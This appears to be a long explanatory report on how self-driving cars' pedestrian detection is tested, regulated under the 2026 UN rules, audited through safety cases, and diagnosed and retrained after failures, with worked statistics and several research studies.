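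The weather was fair throughout. Tesla's system relies on cameras alone, so an outsider would most want results from rain, fog and glare. AMCI planned to test rain and fog in its next phase, calling them the "ultimate acid test". The release describes the firm as independent and unbiased but does not say who paid for the drive.

### What a few runs can prove

The tests differ widely in how much control the testers had, how closely the conditions resembled ordinary driving, and who chose them.

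| Test | Repeatability | Realism | Sample | Who chose the conditions | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS clothing study | High | Dummy on a track, strips on black clothing | 167 runs, 3 cars | IIHS | IIHS, with insurers' money |
| AAA, 2025 | High | Dummy on a dry track, real work clothing | 80 runs, 4 cars | AAA | AAA and its Southern California club |
| Euro NCAP, 2026 | High on the track, unclear for manufacturers' data | Wider range of scenarios | Random checks of predicted results | Working group including manufacturers | Euro NCAP, with manufacturers providing most perception evidence |
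| Dongchedi | Low | Real roads, staged hazards | Up to 15 scenarios per car | Dongchedi | Dongchedi with CCTV |
| AMCI | Low | Ordinary traffic in fair weather | Over 1,000 miles, one system | AMCI | AMCI, funding undisclosed |

The few staged runs in each of these tests show almost nothing about how often a car fails on the road, because the tests don't measure how often a car meets people in full high-visibility clothing on unlit roads. Larger samples don't necessarily solve this. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,894 IIHS runs with 212 vehicles but excluded runs without automatic braking, so its data can show how cars brake once they respond, but not how often they fail to respond.

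Crash records suggest that track tests reflect real-world performance to some extent. IIHS found that pedestrian emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, where failures were also most common in the track tests. But results for one kind of vehicle may not apply to another. IIHS reported in October 2026 that cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups lag behind passenger vehicles in preventing frontal crashes.

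A repeatable failure matters even if the situation that causes it is rare. The Accord hit the dummy in high-visibility clothing in all five night runs. If it failed in less than 55% of such runs, the chance of five failures in a row would be below 5%, which suggests that it fails in most of them. People who repair roads at night normally work in these conditions, so the car's average performance across all pedestrians does not reflect their risk.

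By the same calculation, the Camry's failure rate could be as high as 45%, even though it avoided the dummy in all five runs of that test. The Forester failed only once in 53 runs, but its failure rate could still be as high as about 9%. Five runs can therefore be enough to show a manufacturer that something needs fixing, but not to assure a buyer that the car will reliably stop.

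## What do regulators and auditors check for themselves?

An authority needs far more evidence than a few track runs can give before it lets a driverless car onto the road, and usually only the developer has that evidence. The first worldwide rules for automated driving rely mainly on the developer's evidence and let authorities decide whether to run their own tests.

### The UN rules of June 2026

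A UN forum adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules come in two versions with the same technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, probably including the EU's members, Japan and South Korea, and these countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to write it into national law.

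Both versions cover systems that perform the whole driving task within set limits, from a car that lets its driver look away on a motorway to a robotaxi. Ordinary driver assistance is outside their scope. A manufacturer has four main duties:

- It must run a *safety management system*, meaning the organisation and procedures with which it finds and controls risks.
- It must write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use.
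- It must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- It must monitor the cars in service and report dangerous events.

The system has to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful" human driver. In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). By contrast, the EU's existing regulation for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, relies mainly on performance requirements and tests, and uses the manufacturer's documents to supplement them.

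A fixed test cannot demonstrate a very low failure rate in any affordable number of runs, and manufacturers can tune their cars to any test they know in advance. But without a fixed test, it is harder to say when a car has failed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objects that nobody can yet measure the "competent and careful" driver, and that the draft did not specify how many scenarios are enough. Consumer Reports (2026), which usually wants stricter rules than the industry does, also considers comparing a car with such a driver insufficient without objective criteria.

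The UN Regulation is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the Regulation will count as adopted and take effect on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. In CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the secretary of the responsible UN working party also expects January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date about a month after the vote, which conflicts with the notice.

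The template has no direct effect on American cars. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each signatory is supposed to start incorporating all or part of it, or explain in writing why it can't. Since then, NHTSA has invited comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and testing. In January, China's representative told the working party that her country's regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

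### Inside a safety case

The UN rules call for a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The table gives an invented example about pedestrians and shows how much of it an assessor can check on paper.

| Part | Example | What an assessor can check on paper | What takes new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car detects pedestrians in time to stop | Whether "in time" has a distance for each speed | Whether the car detects them at that distance |
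| Argument | Misses are rare in every condition found in the area | Whether the list includes spray and dirty lenses | Whether it leaves out a condition that nobody thought of |
| Evidence | 3 misses in 30,000 encounters | Whether the encounters are independent and someone has checked the labels | Whether the rate holds for encounters the developer did not choose |

An assessor can sometimes reject a manufacturer's conclusion from the reported figures alone, without testing the car. Suppose the manufacturer concludes from the last row that the car misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000. Three misses in 30,000 encounters give a best estimate of exactly 1 in 10,000, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900, so the data don't support the conclusion.

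The assessor can't find out in this way whether the 30,000 encounters include enough people in dark clothes, or whether the labellers missed the same people the software missed. To check, the assessor needs the recordings, and sometimes new ones.

### What an authority may test

Under the UN rules, an authority can run *confirmatory tests* to check part of the safety case. The Alliance says the draft template let each country decide whether to run these tests and did not define the scenarios precisely. It fears the tests will duplicate the manufacturer's own, and suggests that an audit of the manufacturer's test process could replace them. If an authority accepted that suggestion, only the manufacturer would have tested the car.

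Under the UN Regulation, an assessor would choose test scenarios based on the driving feature, the conditions it is designed for and the scenarios in the safety case, according to a European Commission note summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The assessor may also consider the manufacturer's description of the system and its safety claims. Tests can be virtual, and they can take place inside the feature's design conditions, at their edge or outside them.

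An assessor can run a negative test on the whole car by testing it outside its design conditions. For example, if a robotaxi is not approved for thick fog, the assessor can check whether it recognises the fog and stops safely. The test doesn't require access to the object list, and it checks a point on which a safety case may well be optimistic.

Virtual tests are weaker evidence about perception. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the test relies on how the manufacturer modelled conditions such as fog. Some simulators also give the planner a finished list of objects, so the test skips perception entirely. If the assessor chooses scenarios from the safety case, the test will also miss any hazard the manufacturer overlooked, unless the assessor adds scenarios from elsewhere.

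Consumer Reports describes the draft's performance requirements as covering behaviour on the road, such as detecting and responding to relevant objects and preventing collisions. An assessor can test this with a dummy on a track but, as in the consumer track tests, can't tell from late braking whether perception or the brake settings were at fault.

How much an authority checks will also depend on its expertise. At a January meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the paragraph on authorities' competence also applies to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative replied that it applies only to the authority that grants the approval. Driverless cars could therefore be on a country's roads even though its own authority lacks the skills to assess their safety case. The Alliance claims that no country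 can yet assess safety cases in the depth that the draft calls for. It has an interest in lighter review, but if it is right, the quality of a few granting authorities will matter a lot.

The drafters are still working on these gaps. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists several papers from the autumn of 2026:

- The United Kingdom found requirements in the Regulation that have no matching provision for assessing them. It asked whether to align the assessment section with the requirements, simplify it or remove it.
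- The European Commission listed open questions about testing, including how to test whether a safety case is suitable.
- Japan proposed a review of how the rules apply to end-to-end systems, because outsiders can see little of how they reach decisions and have difficulty reproducing their failures.
- The Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would cover data, model development and verification. It would avoid the need for AI test procedures specific to each product, and for a new approval after each model update.

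The Dutch proposal would rely even more on process. This is practical because a company that frequently updates its software can't wait for a new approval each time. But a well-run process can still produce an update that fails to detect cyclists, and without a test after the update, only the developer can notice before the cars are back on the road.

### Monitoring by the car itself

The UN rules compensate for the lack of fixed tests partly through monitoring. Manufacturers must report critical events quickly and broader trends periodically. According to the Alliance, the draft's reporting thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires towing. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian but drives past without hitting her, the failure may not meet either of these thresholds.

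The European Commission has studied indicators that could reveal danger before a crash, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded ordinary drivers. An indicator's *area under the curve* is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832.

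These are good results for human drivers, but such indicators can miss perception failures in an automated car, because the car normally calculates distances from its own object list. If the software misses a pedestrian, it calculates no distance or time to collision for her, and the drive looks safe. To find such misses, the company would have to keep the raw sensor data and process it again with better software, or compare it with an outside record such as the school camera's footage in the Santa Monica crash.

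Consumer Reports wants companies to report the miles driven with the system switched on, because crash counts mean little without them. It also wants to know whether the system was outside its design conditions at the time of a crash and whether remote staff were helping it. This information would make crash rates comparable between companies.

### What the standards require of test data

Three industry standards help developers assemble evidence about perception. Under ISO 21448, the standard on hazards in a fault-free system, developers search for triggering conditions, test the known ones and argue that the unknown ones are rare enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists what a safety case must cover but lets developers set the performance targets. ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning in road vehicles, including the datasets that developers use to train and test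 it.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a survey by engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, describes existing standards as high-level guidance. It recommends that developers turn the desired properties of a dataset into measurable requirements, and link each one to a safety requirement and to evidence.

Requirements for separating training and test data should be measurable so that auditors can check them. A developer might claim that the two sets are independent because no recording appears in both. The same is true of nuScenes, although most of its test samples come from places that also appear in the training data. A measurable requirement might be that every test recording is at least 100 metres from the nearest training recording. An auditor could then check compliance from two lists of coordinates, without running the software or looking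 at any images.

Test data kept well separated from the training data may still have the same faults. If the company's labelling rules leave out people sitting on the kerb, both sets will omit them, and a detector can miss them without lowering its score. An outsider who labels a small sample under different rules would notice the gap. Keeping the datasets separate is therefore a weaker condition than having another party collect the data, although it is easier to write into a standard.

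The data also keeps changing. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the *data flywheel*, in which a company flags wrong predictions from its cars, has people relabel them, retrains the model and sends it back to the cars. This is a sensible way to improve software, but if a flagged scene goes into the training set while other frames from the same drive stay in the test set, the two sets are no longer independent. An auditor who approved the split between training and test data last year would have to check it again.

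### Tests that Tesla ran for NHTSA

The United States has fixed pass-or-fail tests for driver assistance. NHTSA recently added four to its programme for new cars: pedestrian emergency braking, lane keeping assistance, blind spot warning and blind spot intervention. The Canadian car website Auto123 reports that 2026 Tesla Model Ys built on or after 12 November 2025 were the first vehicles to pass all four.

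For 2026, Tesla ran these tests itself under NHTSA's new procedures and sent the data to the agency, which reviewed and confirmed the results. NHTSA planned to start its own testing under those procedures with 2027 model-year cars.

If a manufacturer's test data include the positions of the car and the dummy, NHTSA can check the speeds, the timing and whether the car stopped. It can't tell from the data whether the manufacturer sent all of its runs. If a car has a 60% chance of passing a series of runs, a manufacturer that submits only its best series has an 84% chance of a pass within two attempts and 94% within three. Nothing suggests that Tesla did this, but NHTSA could rule it out by having manufacturers announce each series in advance, or by repeating a few runs on a car bought from a dealer.

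The pass also covers only a narrow set of conditions. Auto123 reports that NHTSA was also investigating at the time whether Tesla's camera-based system can work in fog, dust and sun glare when it drives the car.

### Edge Case's review of Aurora

Some companies hire outsiders to review their safety case. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, hired the engineering firm Edge Case for a three-month review, according to Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*. Edge Case examined the structure of the whole safety case and a representative sample of the evidence. It compared Aurora's documents with NHTSA guidance, UL 4600 and other industry standards, and found the case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

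This finding is about the argument and how well Aurora maintains it. Trucknews mentions no test in which Edge Case ran Aurora's perception system on Edge Case's own data, so the reviewers judged evidence that Aurora had produced. Only their judgement could be independent, and even that is open to question because Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora said that he took no part in selecting the project or reviewing the findings. That may be true, but a reviewer with no such connection would be more convincing.

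Auditors who review only a sample of the evidence can miss serious flaws. Suppose a safety case cites 500 pieces of evidence, ten of them seriously flawed, and the auditors examine 50 at random. They have about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the ten. They can improve on this by concentrating on the evidence that the main claims depend on most. But if the developer never considered a hazard, there may be no evidence about it to sample.

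Waymo has also commissioned outside audits. Readers of any such audit need to know who chose the evidence and whether the auditors ran the perception software on recordings the company had never seen.

The draft UN template requires an independent review of each safety case, but the Alliance notes that the draft did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers, because outsiders would need confidential information and qualified ones may be scarce. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to carry out the assessment or require independent experts to do so, since otherwise safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". In its December 2024 survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for self-driving cars and another 20% somewhat supported one. Unlike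 a review of documents, the test would check whether the cars detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver does.

### Faults on paper and faults on the road

Some dangerous faults are easier to find by auditing a car's design than by testing it on the road. An engineer reading Uber's design documents could have questioned the rules on tracking history and delayed braking before the car in Tempe was driven on public roads. To find the same problems on a track, testers would have had to stage a crossing in which the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, and a standard dummy in ordinary clothes might never have caused that. Audits can also cover how a company labels data and what it does after a failure, which testing a single car can't reveal.

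Tests are useful because a safety case can be logical and complete by current standards but still wrong. For example, a manufacturer might argue that reflective clothing makes pedestrians easier for its cars to detect because it makes them easier for human drivers to see. An auditor could well accept that argument, but IIHS's clothing tests showed that reflective clothing doesn't help some cars detect pedestrians.

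The Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to cover all complex traffic situations. That is a fair reason not to base approval on their tests alone, but partial tests can still be useful. An auditor who has read the safety case knows which assumptions matter most and which have the least evidence, and can collect data on just those.

Suppose a company claims, based on its own recordings, that its system misses no more than 1% of pedestrians in heavy spray. An outsider records 300 new encounters with pedestrians in spray, using the same type of sensors, and the company runs its software on them once under supervision. A system with a 1% miss rate would miss about three pedestrians on average, and ten or more only about one time in a thousand. If the system misses ten, the claim is almost certainly false for these recordings. Both sides would still have to check the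 labels and sensor calibration for those ten cases before the company revises its claim.

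## How is a failed test turned into something a developer can repair?

An outside tester who finds that a car missed ten pedestrians in road spray has shown that the company's claim is wrong, but not why the car missed them. Engineers can repair a fault much more easily when they can reproduce it, so they need a record complete enough to make the same software miss the same pedestrian again.

### What a failure report should contain

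Suppose an outsider records pedestrians on rainy nights with the same sensors that a company's car uses, and the company's software misses a woman in a dark coat who is about to cross. The table lists what the outsider should send the developer.

| Item | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| Recordings from all sensors on a common clock, starting several seconds before the miss | Tracking depends on earlier frames, so a single image may not reproduce the miss |
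| Calibration, meaning each sensor's position, direction and lens data | A wrongly set camera height can look like a software error |
| Software version and settings | A different version may detect her |
| Reference data on her position, with its accuracy | The developer can rule out a wrong label |
| Hazard tags, such as rain, darkness and dark clothing | The developer can search for similar cases |
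| Expected output, such as "pedestrian, within 1 metre of her true position, from 40 metres away" | Both sides can see which requirement the car failed |
| Actual output, if the tester has it | A missing object, a wrong class and a wrong position need different repairs |
| Number of repeat runs, and of similar cases that the car passed | A failure in five runs out of five is easier to trace than one in fifty |

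Testers can take the tags from an existing scheme, such as WildDash's ten hazards with their severity ratings.

A failure report should state the expected output, which is easy to leave out because it seems obvious. Hoss and colleagues point out that ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in car electronics, assumes that engineers can specify everything a system should do, which nobody can do for perception software except by pointing to its training data. When Empa's camera ignored a pedestrian just after sunrise, the researchers couldn't tell whether the product had fallen short of its specification. Stating the expected output at least makes clear what the tester and the developer disagree about.

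Consumer track tests rarely provide most of these items. IIHS could tell Honda what the dummy wore, how the scene was lit and how fast the car was going, but it had no recording from the car's sensors, so Honda would have to repeat the runs with its own logging equipment.

### Finding the faulty stage

The developer first replays the recording through the software version named in the report. If the woman now appears in the object list, timing may have caused the original miss. For example, the car's computer may have been overloaded and dropped some frames. If the software misses her again, engineers can check the system one stage at a time.

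| Stage | What engineers check | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Whether she is visible in the image or the lidar points | Clean, move or replace the sensor |
| Detector | Whether it reports her, and with what confidence | Retrain it or change the threshold |
| Tracker | Whether it links her detections into one lasting track | Change the tracking rules |
| Fusion | Whether she is still there after the software merges the sensors' data | Change how it resolves disagreements |
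| Planner | Whether the car brakes in simulation when she is in the object list | Change the planner |

A quick way to narrow down where the fault lies is to replace one stage's output with the reference data and run the rest as usual. If the simulated car brakes when it receives a correct object list, the fault lies before the planner. If the tracker follows the woman when it receives correct detections, the fault probably lies in the detector or the sensor.

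Sometimes two stages fail together. Suppose the detector processes ten frames a second and reports objects with a confidence of at least 0.30, and the tracker adds an object to the list after three detections in a row.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Detected | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

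The detector finds the woman in six of the eight frames, but the tracker doesn't add her to the object list until the last frame. By then 0.7 seconds have passed since the first detection, and a car at 50 km/h has travelled almost 10 metres. If the tracker accepted three detections in any four frames, it would add her at frame 4, more than 5 metres earlier, but it would also add more phantom objects. Another possible repair is to retrain the detector, which might raise the two low values. Uber's repair after the Tempe crash was a change to a tracking rule.

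This method works only if engineers can separate the system's stages. Abbaspour and colleagues note that some end-to-end systems have no explicit perception task. These systems have no object list to replace, so engineers have to use probing or paired scenes with and without the pedestrian instead.

### The retraining cycle

If the detector is at fault, adding this one recording to the training data will probably not help much. The developer needs many similar cases and can look for them in its fleet's recordings. The search can't rely on the current detector to find pedestrians in the rain, because it would then leave out the pedestrians the detector misses, which are the cases the developer needs.

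One alternative is to search for images by description with a network such as CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, used CLIP to rank everyday photographs against 180 written descriptions, then checked the best matches by hand. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the descriptions. A fleet has far more images to search, but some descriptions will still have too few matches.

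Abbaspour and colleagues, the Qualcomm engineers who describe the data flywheel, explain how companies prepare the new data. Vision-language models help select the recordings, and other models that run outside the car draft the labels. Software checks the labels for errors, and people verify complex scenes, such as those where several road users hide one another. But if the labelling model also misses people in dark coats, retraining on the new data will teach the detector to ignore them.

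The Qualcomm engineers also give a second-hand account of two car companies. Waymo, they write, uses a "Critic" model to flag poor driving in over 100 million autonomous miles and feeds these cases into a simulator. Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. These figures measure how much material the companies can search, not how many reported failures they have repaired. A model that judges driving may not flag a pedestrian the car failed to detect if the car passed without incident, so outside reports can add cases that the company's own search leaves out.

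Before releasing a new version, the developer has to test for *regressions*, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. It could do this by running both versions on test data containing the same 10,000 pedestrians.

| | Pedestrians | Missed before | Repaired | Newly missed | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9,600 | 180 | 58 | 13 | 135 |
| Children | 400 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
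| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 60 | 25 | 165 |

The total falls by 35, so a developer who looked only at that figure would release the new version, but it misses 50% more children than the old one. If retraining had made no difference to how well children are detected, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1% of the time. The original recording of the woman in the dark coat should stay in the regression tests, so that a later update can't bring the fault back unnoticed.

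### When do single failures form a pattern?

Searching, labelling and retraining are expensive, so the developer needs to know whether the woman was an isolated case. Engineers call a group of test cases that share a describable property a *slice*. Suppose the software misses 40 of 200 pedestrians in night rain and 10 of 200 on dry nights, or 20% and 5%. The two-proportion z-test divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance would produce if both slices had the same miss rate, here 12.5%:

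$$z=\frac{0.20-0.05}{\sqrt{0.125\times 0.875\times\left(\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{200}\right)}}\approx 4.5$$

A difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about six times in a million.

But testers rarely look at just one slice. If they run twenty independent tests on slices with no real effect, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold is 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for each slice becomes 0.25%, or a z of about 3.0. Night rain still passes easily, but a slice with 22 misses in 200 would not, because its z is 2.2 against the same dry nights.

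The calculation also assumes that the pedestrians are independent. If they came in groups of ten from the same streets, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 200 pedestrians would count as about 105 independent ones, and z would fall to 3.3. The result would still pass, but by a much smaller margin.

Even a real difference may have a cause other than rain. Pedestrians in the rain may have been farther away, perhaps because the tester drove on wider roads that night. The developer can check by comparing pedestrians at similar distances. The table shows two possible results, both with the same totals of 40 and 10 misses.

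| | Night rain | Dry night |
|---|---|---|
| Result 1, beyond 40 metres | 40 of 160 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Result 1, within 40 metres | 0 of 40 | 0 of 160 |
| Result 2, beyond 40 metres | 30 of 100 (30%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Result 2, within 40 metres | 10 of 100 (10%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |

In the first result, distance explains the whole gap, so collecting more images of rain would waste money. In the second, rain makes a large difference at both distances.

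Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, handle distance more bluntly, by removing pedestrians who take up few pixels before searching for weak slices. They do this partly because size affects performance so strongly that it would dominate the results. Removing these pedestrians also makes the other properties easier to recognise. But a child takes up fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, so the filter will remove some children who are close to the car.

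### Slices from a list and slices from an algorithm

Testers can define the slices in advance or let an algorithm look for groups of similar failures. Gannamaneni and colleagues start from a list of properties that matter for safety, such as age, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden. CLIP tags each pedestrian with these properties where the dataset has no labels for them, and a search program then looks for single properties and pairs of properties with unusually high error rates.

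CLIP's tags are often wrong. On Cityscapes, only about 65% of the pedestrians it tagged as wearing dark clothes actually did, according to a check of 60 samples. Such mistakes mix the two groups and make a weakness look smaller than it is. If the software misses a share $a$ of the tagged pedestrians and $b$ of the others, and the tags are right for shares $p$ and $q$ of the two groups, the corrected miss rate is

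$$r=\frac{a\,q-b\,(1-p)}{p+q-1}$$

If the software misses 26% of the people tagged as one group and 12% of those tagged as the other, and the tags are 80% and 90% correct respectively, the corrected miss rate for the first group is 30%. The formula assumes that the software misses wrongly tagged people as often as correctly tagged ones, which the researchers found is not always true.

The correction was tested on photographs of celebrities that had human labels. The image classifier failed to recognise 69% of women in hats as people. The estimate from CLIP's tags was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For beardless people in hats, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% when the true figure was 51%.

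They then applied the method to public models for road scenes. For a Faster R-CNN detector on BDD100K, a large set of American dashcam images, the worst of the top five slices covered 14% of the pedestrians and had an estimated error rate of 22%, about 16 percentage points above average. For this model and another on Cityscapes, the slices repeatedly involved skin colour, clothing colour and partly hidden people.

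In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) work without a list. They convert each image into a string of numbers that reflects its content, group images that are similar in both content and errors, and then find words that fit each group. To measure how well this works, they built 1,235 test problems with known weak slices, caused by rare examples, misleading correlations or wrong labels. The cause matters for repairs because more data helps when examples are rare, but doesn't fix wrong labels if the new data has the same labelling errors.

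*GH-ESD*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Apple, describes a third method that combines the two approaches. The researchers have a language model suggest what might cause failures and add patterns found in the images, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". They keep a suggestion only if errors become more frequent as images match it more closely. On their main measure, suggestions from general knowledge alone scored 0.62, those from the images alone scored 0.21, and together they scored 0.73.

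The published success rates measure different things:

| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1,235 known slices in photographs, X-rays and brain-wave recordings | Found 36%, with the exact name in 35% of the problems |
| GH-ESD | Failures that experts had sorted into slices, partly from KITTI | 73% of the ten best matches belonged to the right slice |
| Best earlier method in the GH-ESD test | The same | 63% |
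| Gannamaneni and colleagues | Celebrity photographs | The top seven slices included the six weakest |

Gannamaneni and colleagues also ran Domino on the celebrity photographs. Its top slice contained 64% of all misses, so the slice is too broad to tell a developer what to collect. The comparison favours their method, because they judged Domino against slices built from their list. Unlike a list, an algorithm like Domino might reveal a weakness in a property that nobody listed.

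Someone also has to interpret the groups that an algorithm finds. Johnson and colleagues showed groups of photographs to 15 computer-science students and asked them to describe where the model did badly. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on new photographs that matched it. Of the descriptions based on groups from the algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot, 73% and 49% were correct, respectively, compared with 35% for randomly chosen errors. Only Domino's advantage over randomly chosen errors was statistically significant.

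Convincing descriptions were no more likely than average to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two algorithms. The three students who saw each group all agreed on its description in only a quarter of cases. A developer should therefore test a suspected slice on new images before paying for thousands more. The photographs showed subjects such as giraffes and broccoli, so the percentages may differ for road scenes.

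### Children, skin tone and eight pedestrian detectors

The best-known use of predefined slices in this field is a fairness study, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023). Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. They labelled pedestrians' gender and age group by hand and used existing skin-tone labels for BDD100K. They included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hiding them, and counted a person as missed if no detected box had an IoU above 0.5.

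| | Average share missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | |
| Children | 43.89% | 20.14 points |
| Light skin | 30.15% | |
| Dark skin | 29.71% | 0.44 points, not significant |
| Men | 20.32% | |
| Women | 21.52% | 1.19 points, not significant |

All eight detectors missed a significantly higher proportion of children than adults. The average understates the problem for the better detectors. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed 5% of adults but 26% of children. The sample included just 591 children, but the gap is far too large for chance to explain.

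The average gap for skin tone is small, but individual detectors differ in opposite directions. Three detectors missed significantly more light-skinned people, by 2.2 to 3.9 points, while three others missed more dark-skinned people, though not significantly. Li and colleagues use the same z-test as in the night-rain example, with a threshold of 5%. Their main table has 24 comparisons, covering eight detectors and three attributes. After a Bonferroni correction for all 24, only the largest of the three significant skin-tone gaps would remain significant. At night, six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men.

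This doesn't necessarily conflict with Gannamaneni and colleagues' finding that skin colour recurs in weak slices. They also looked at combinations of properties and at partly hidden people, most of whom Li and colleagues left out, and they used tags from CLIP, which are less reliable.

Children's smaller size in the image is a likely cause of the age gap. Li and colleagues show that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have smaller boxes. To find out how much of the gap is due to size, one would have to compare children and adults with boxes of the same height, just as the developer compares pedestrians at the same distance. If the gap disappeared, sharper cameras might help most, but if it remained, the detectors might need more images of children in their training data.

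The study tested research models that anyone can download, not cars. They used single camera images, without the lidar, radar and tracking that many cars have, so the results don't show how often any company's car misses a child. But the results give outsiders a good reason to ask companies for separate figures for children.

### Does retraining help beyond the cases found?

Zhang and colleagues found that detectors often miss bicycles partly hidden by a person. To test a repair, they retrained a Faster R-CNN detector on images of bicycles, giving extra weight to those in which a person partly hid the bicycle. For comparison, they retrained the same detector on the same images without the extra weight.

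| Version | mAP for bicycles | Average recall for bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary retraining on bicycle images | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| Retraining with extra weight on the weak slice | 33.6 | 47.1 |

These scores cover all bicycles, not just the partly hidden ones, so the repair improved the class as a whole. Most of the gain came with the extra weight, which suggests that a good diagnosis helps more than just adding images of the right object. But training a general detector on bicycle images alone could easily make it worse at detecting pedestrians, and these scores wouldn't show that because they cover only bicycles.

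There is some evidence that fixing one weakness can lower a model's performance elsewhere. For example, further training that included WildDash 2's difficult images slightly lowered a model's score on Mapillary. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research to warn that work on one group can worsen a model's performance on others, and that this work may be wasted if the developer has misidentified the weak group.

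Testing a repair on the reported failures makes it look better than it is, because those cases were chosen because the model failed on them. Suppose retraining fixes 25 of the 40 reported misses in night rain, or 63%. On 1,000 new pedestrians in night rain, the old version might miss 200 and the new one 150, a reduction of only 25%.

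## How can failures be shared without spoiling the test?

Once a developer has trained on reported failures, such as the misses in night rain, those cases no longer show how the software handles people it has never seen. But the failed cases are also what help a developer most. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the very end. If a tester did this, the developer would learn how often its software fails but not which cases it fails on.

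Test data also becomes less reliable if the tester publishes only scores, though more slowly. The rate depends on the number of cases and on how many versions developers try.

### How far off can a score be?

The first WildDash had 156 hidden images. Imagine a test of the same size, with 156 independent cases that a system either passes or fails. Its measured failure rate will differ by chance from its rate over all cases of that kind. If a tester scores $k$ systems on $n$ cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that any of the scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$:

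$$P\le 2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}\ \text{ at 95\% confidence}$$

For one system and 156 cases, the error is at most about 11 percentage points. For 100 systems it is about 16, because it is more likely that at least one will score well by chance. The formula is conservative, since it holds for any failure rate. For a single system that fails in about 10% of cases, the usual approximation gives an error of about 5 points. Using about 350 cases, a little over twice as many, would bring the error for 100 systems back down to 11 points.

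But the formula applies only if developers finalize all 100 systems before they see any scores. In practice, they look at the last score, keep the changes that seem to help and drop the others. Some of the changes they keep helped only on these 156 cases, so the final version performs better on the test than on the road, a problem called *adaptive overfitting*.

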